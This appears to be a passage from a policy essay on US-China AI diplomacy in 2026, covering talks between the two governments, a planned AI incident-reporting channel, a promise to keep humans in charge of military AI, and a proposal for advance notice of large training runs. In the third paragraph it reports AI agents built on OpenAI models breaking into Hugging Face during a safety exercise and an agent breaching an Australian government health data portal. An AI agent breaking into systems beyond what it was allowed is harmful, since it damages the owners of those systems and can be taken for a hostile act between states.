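Threats alone cannot give either power reason to believe that holding back is safe, but talks might. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two governments would hold formal talks on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to cover how to keep powerful models away from private groups, according to Semafor.

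The two presidents agreed at the White House in September to set up the dialogue and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. The American announcement calls the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese one calls it AI, according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said that later talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing welcomed the talks but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

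In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might take it for an attack by the United States. A prompt call through the incident channel could explain the accident and give China the details it needed to stop the agent. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He adds that the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information.

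Progress since September has been modest. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides were still establishing the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new chip restrictions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

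The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That is broader than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA did not find the promise in any of the written statements from the meeting. China's account referred to keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The promise would also leave both countries free to build a superintelligence, as long as a person approved its use in war.

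VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel that September's results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought even a modest agreement could be built on. The Cold War offers support for both views. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. But the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s.

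In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range missiles. The United States and China could agree to give similar notice of their largest training runs without admitting inspectors or waiting for the Senate to approve a treaty. Trump and Xi could discuss this in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. Either government could conceal a run, but if the other discovered a huge undeclared run, that would be a much clearer warning than a gradual increase in the share of research done by machines.
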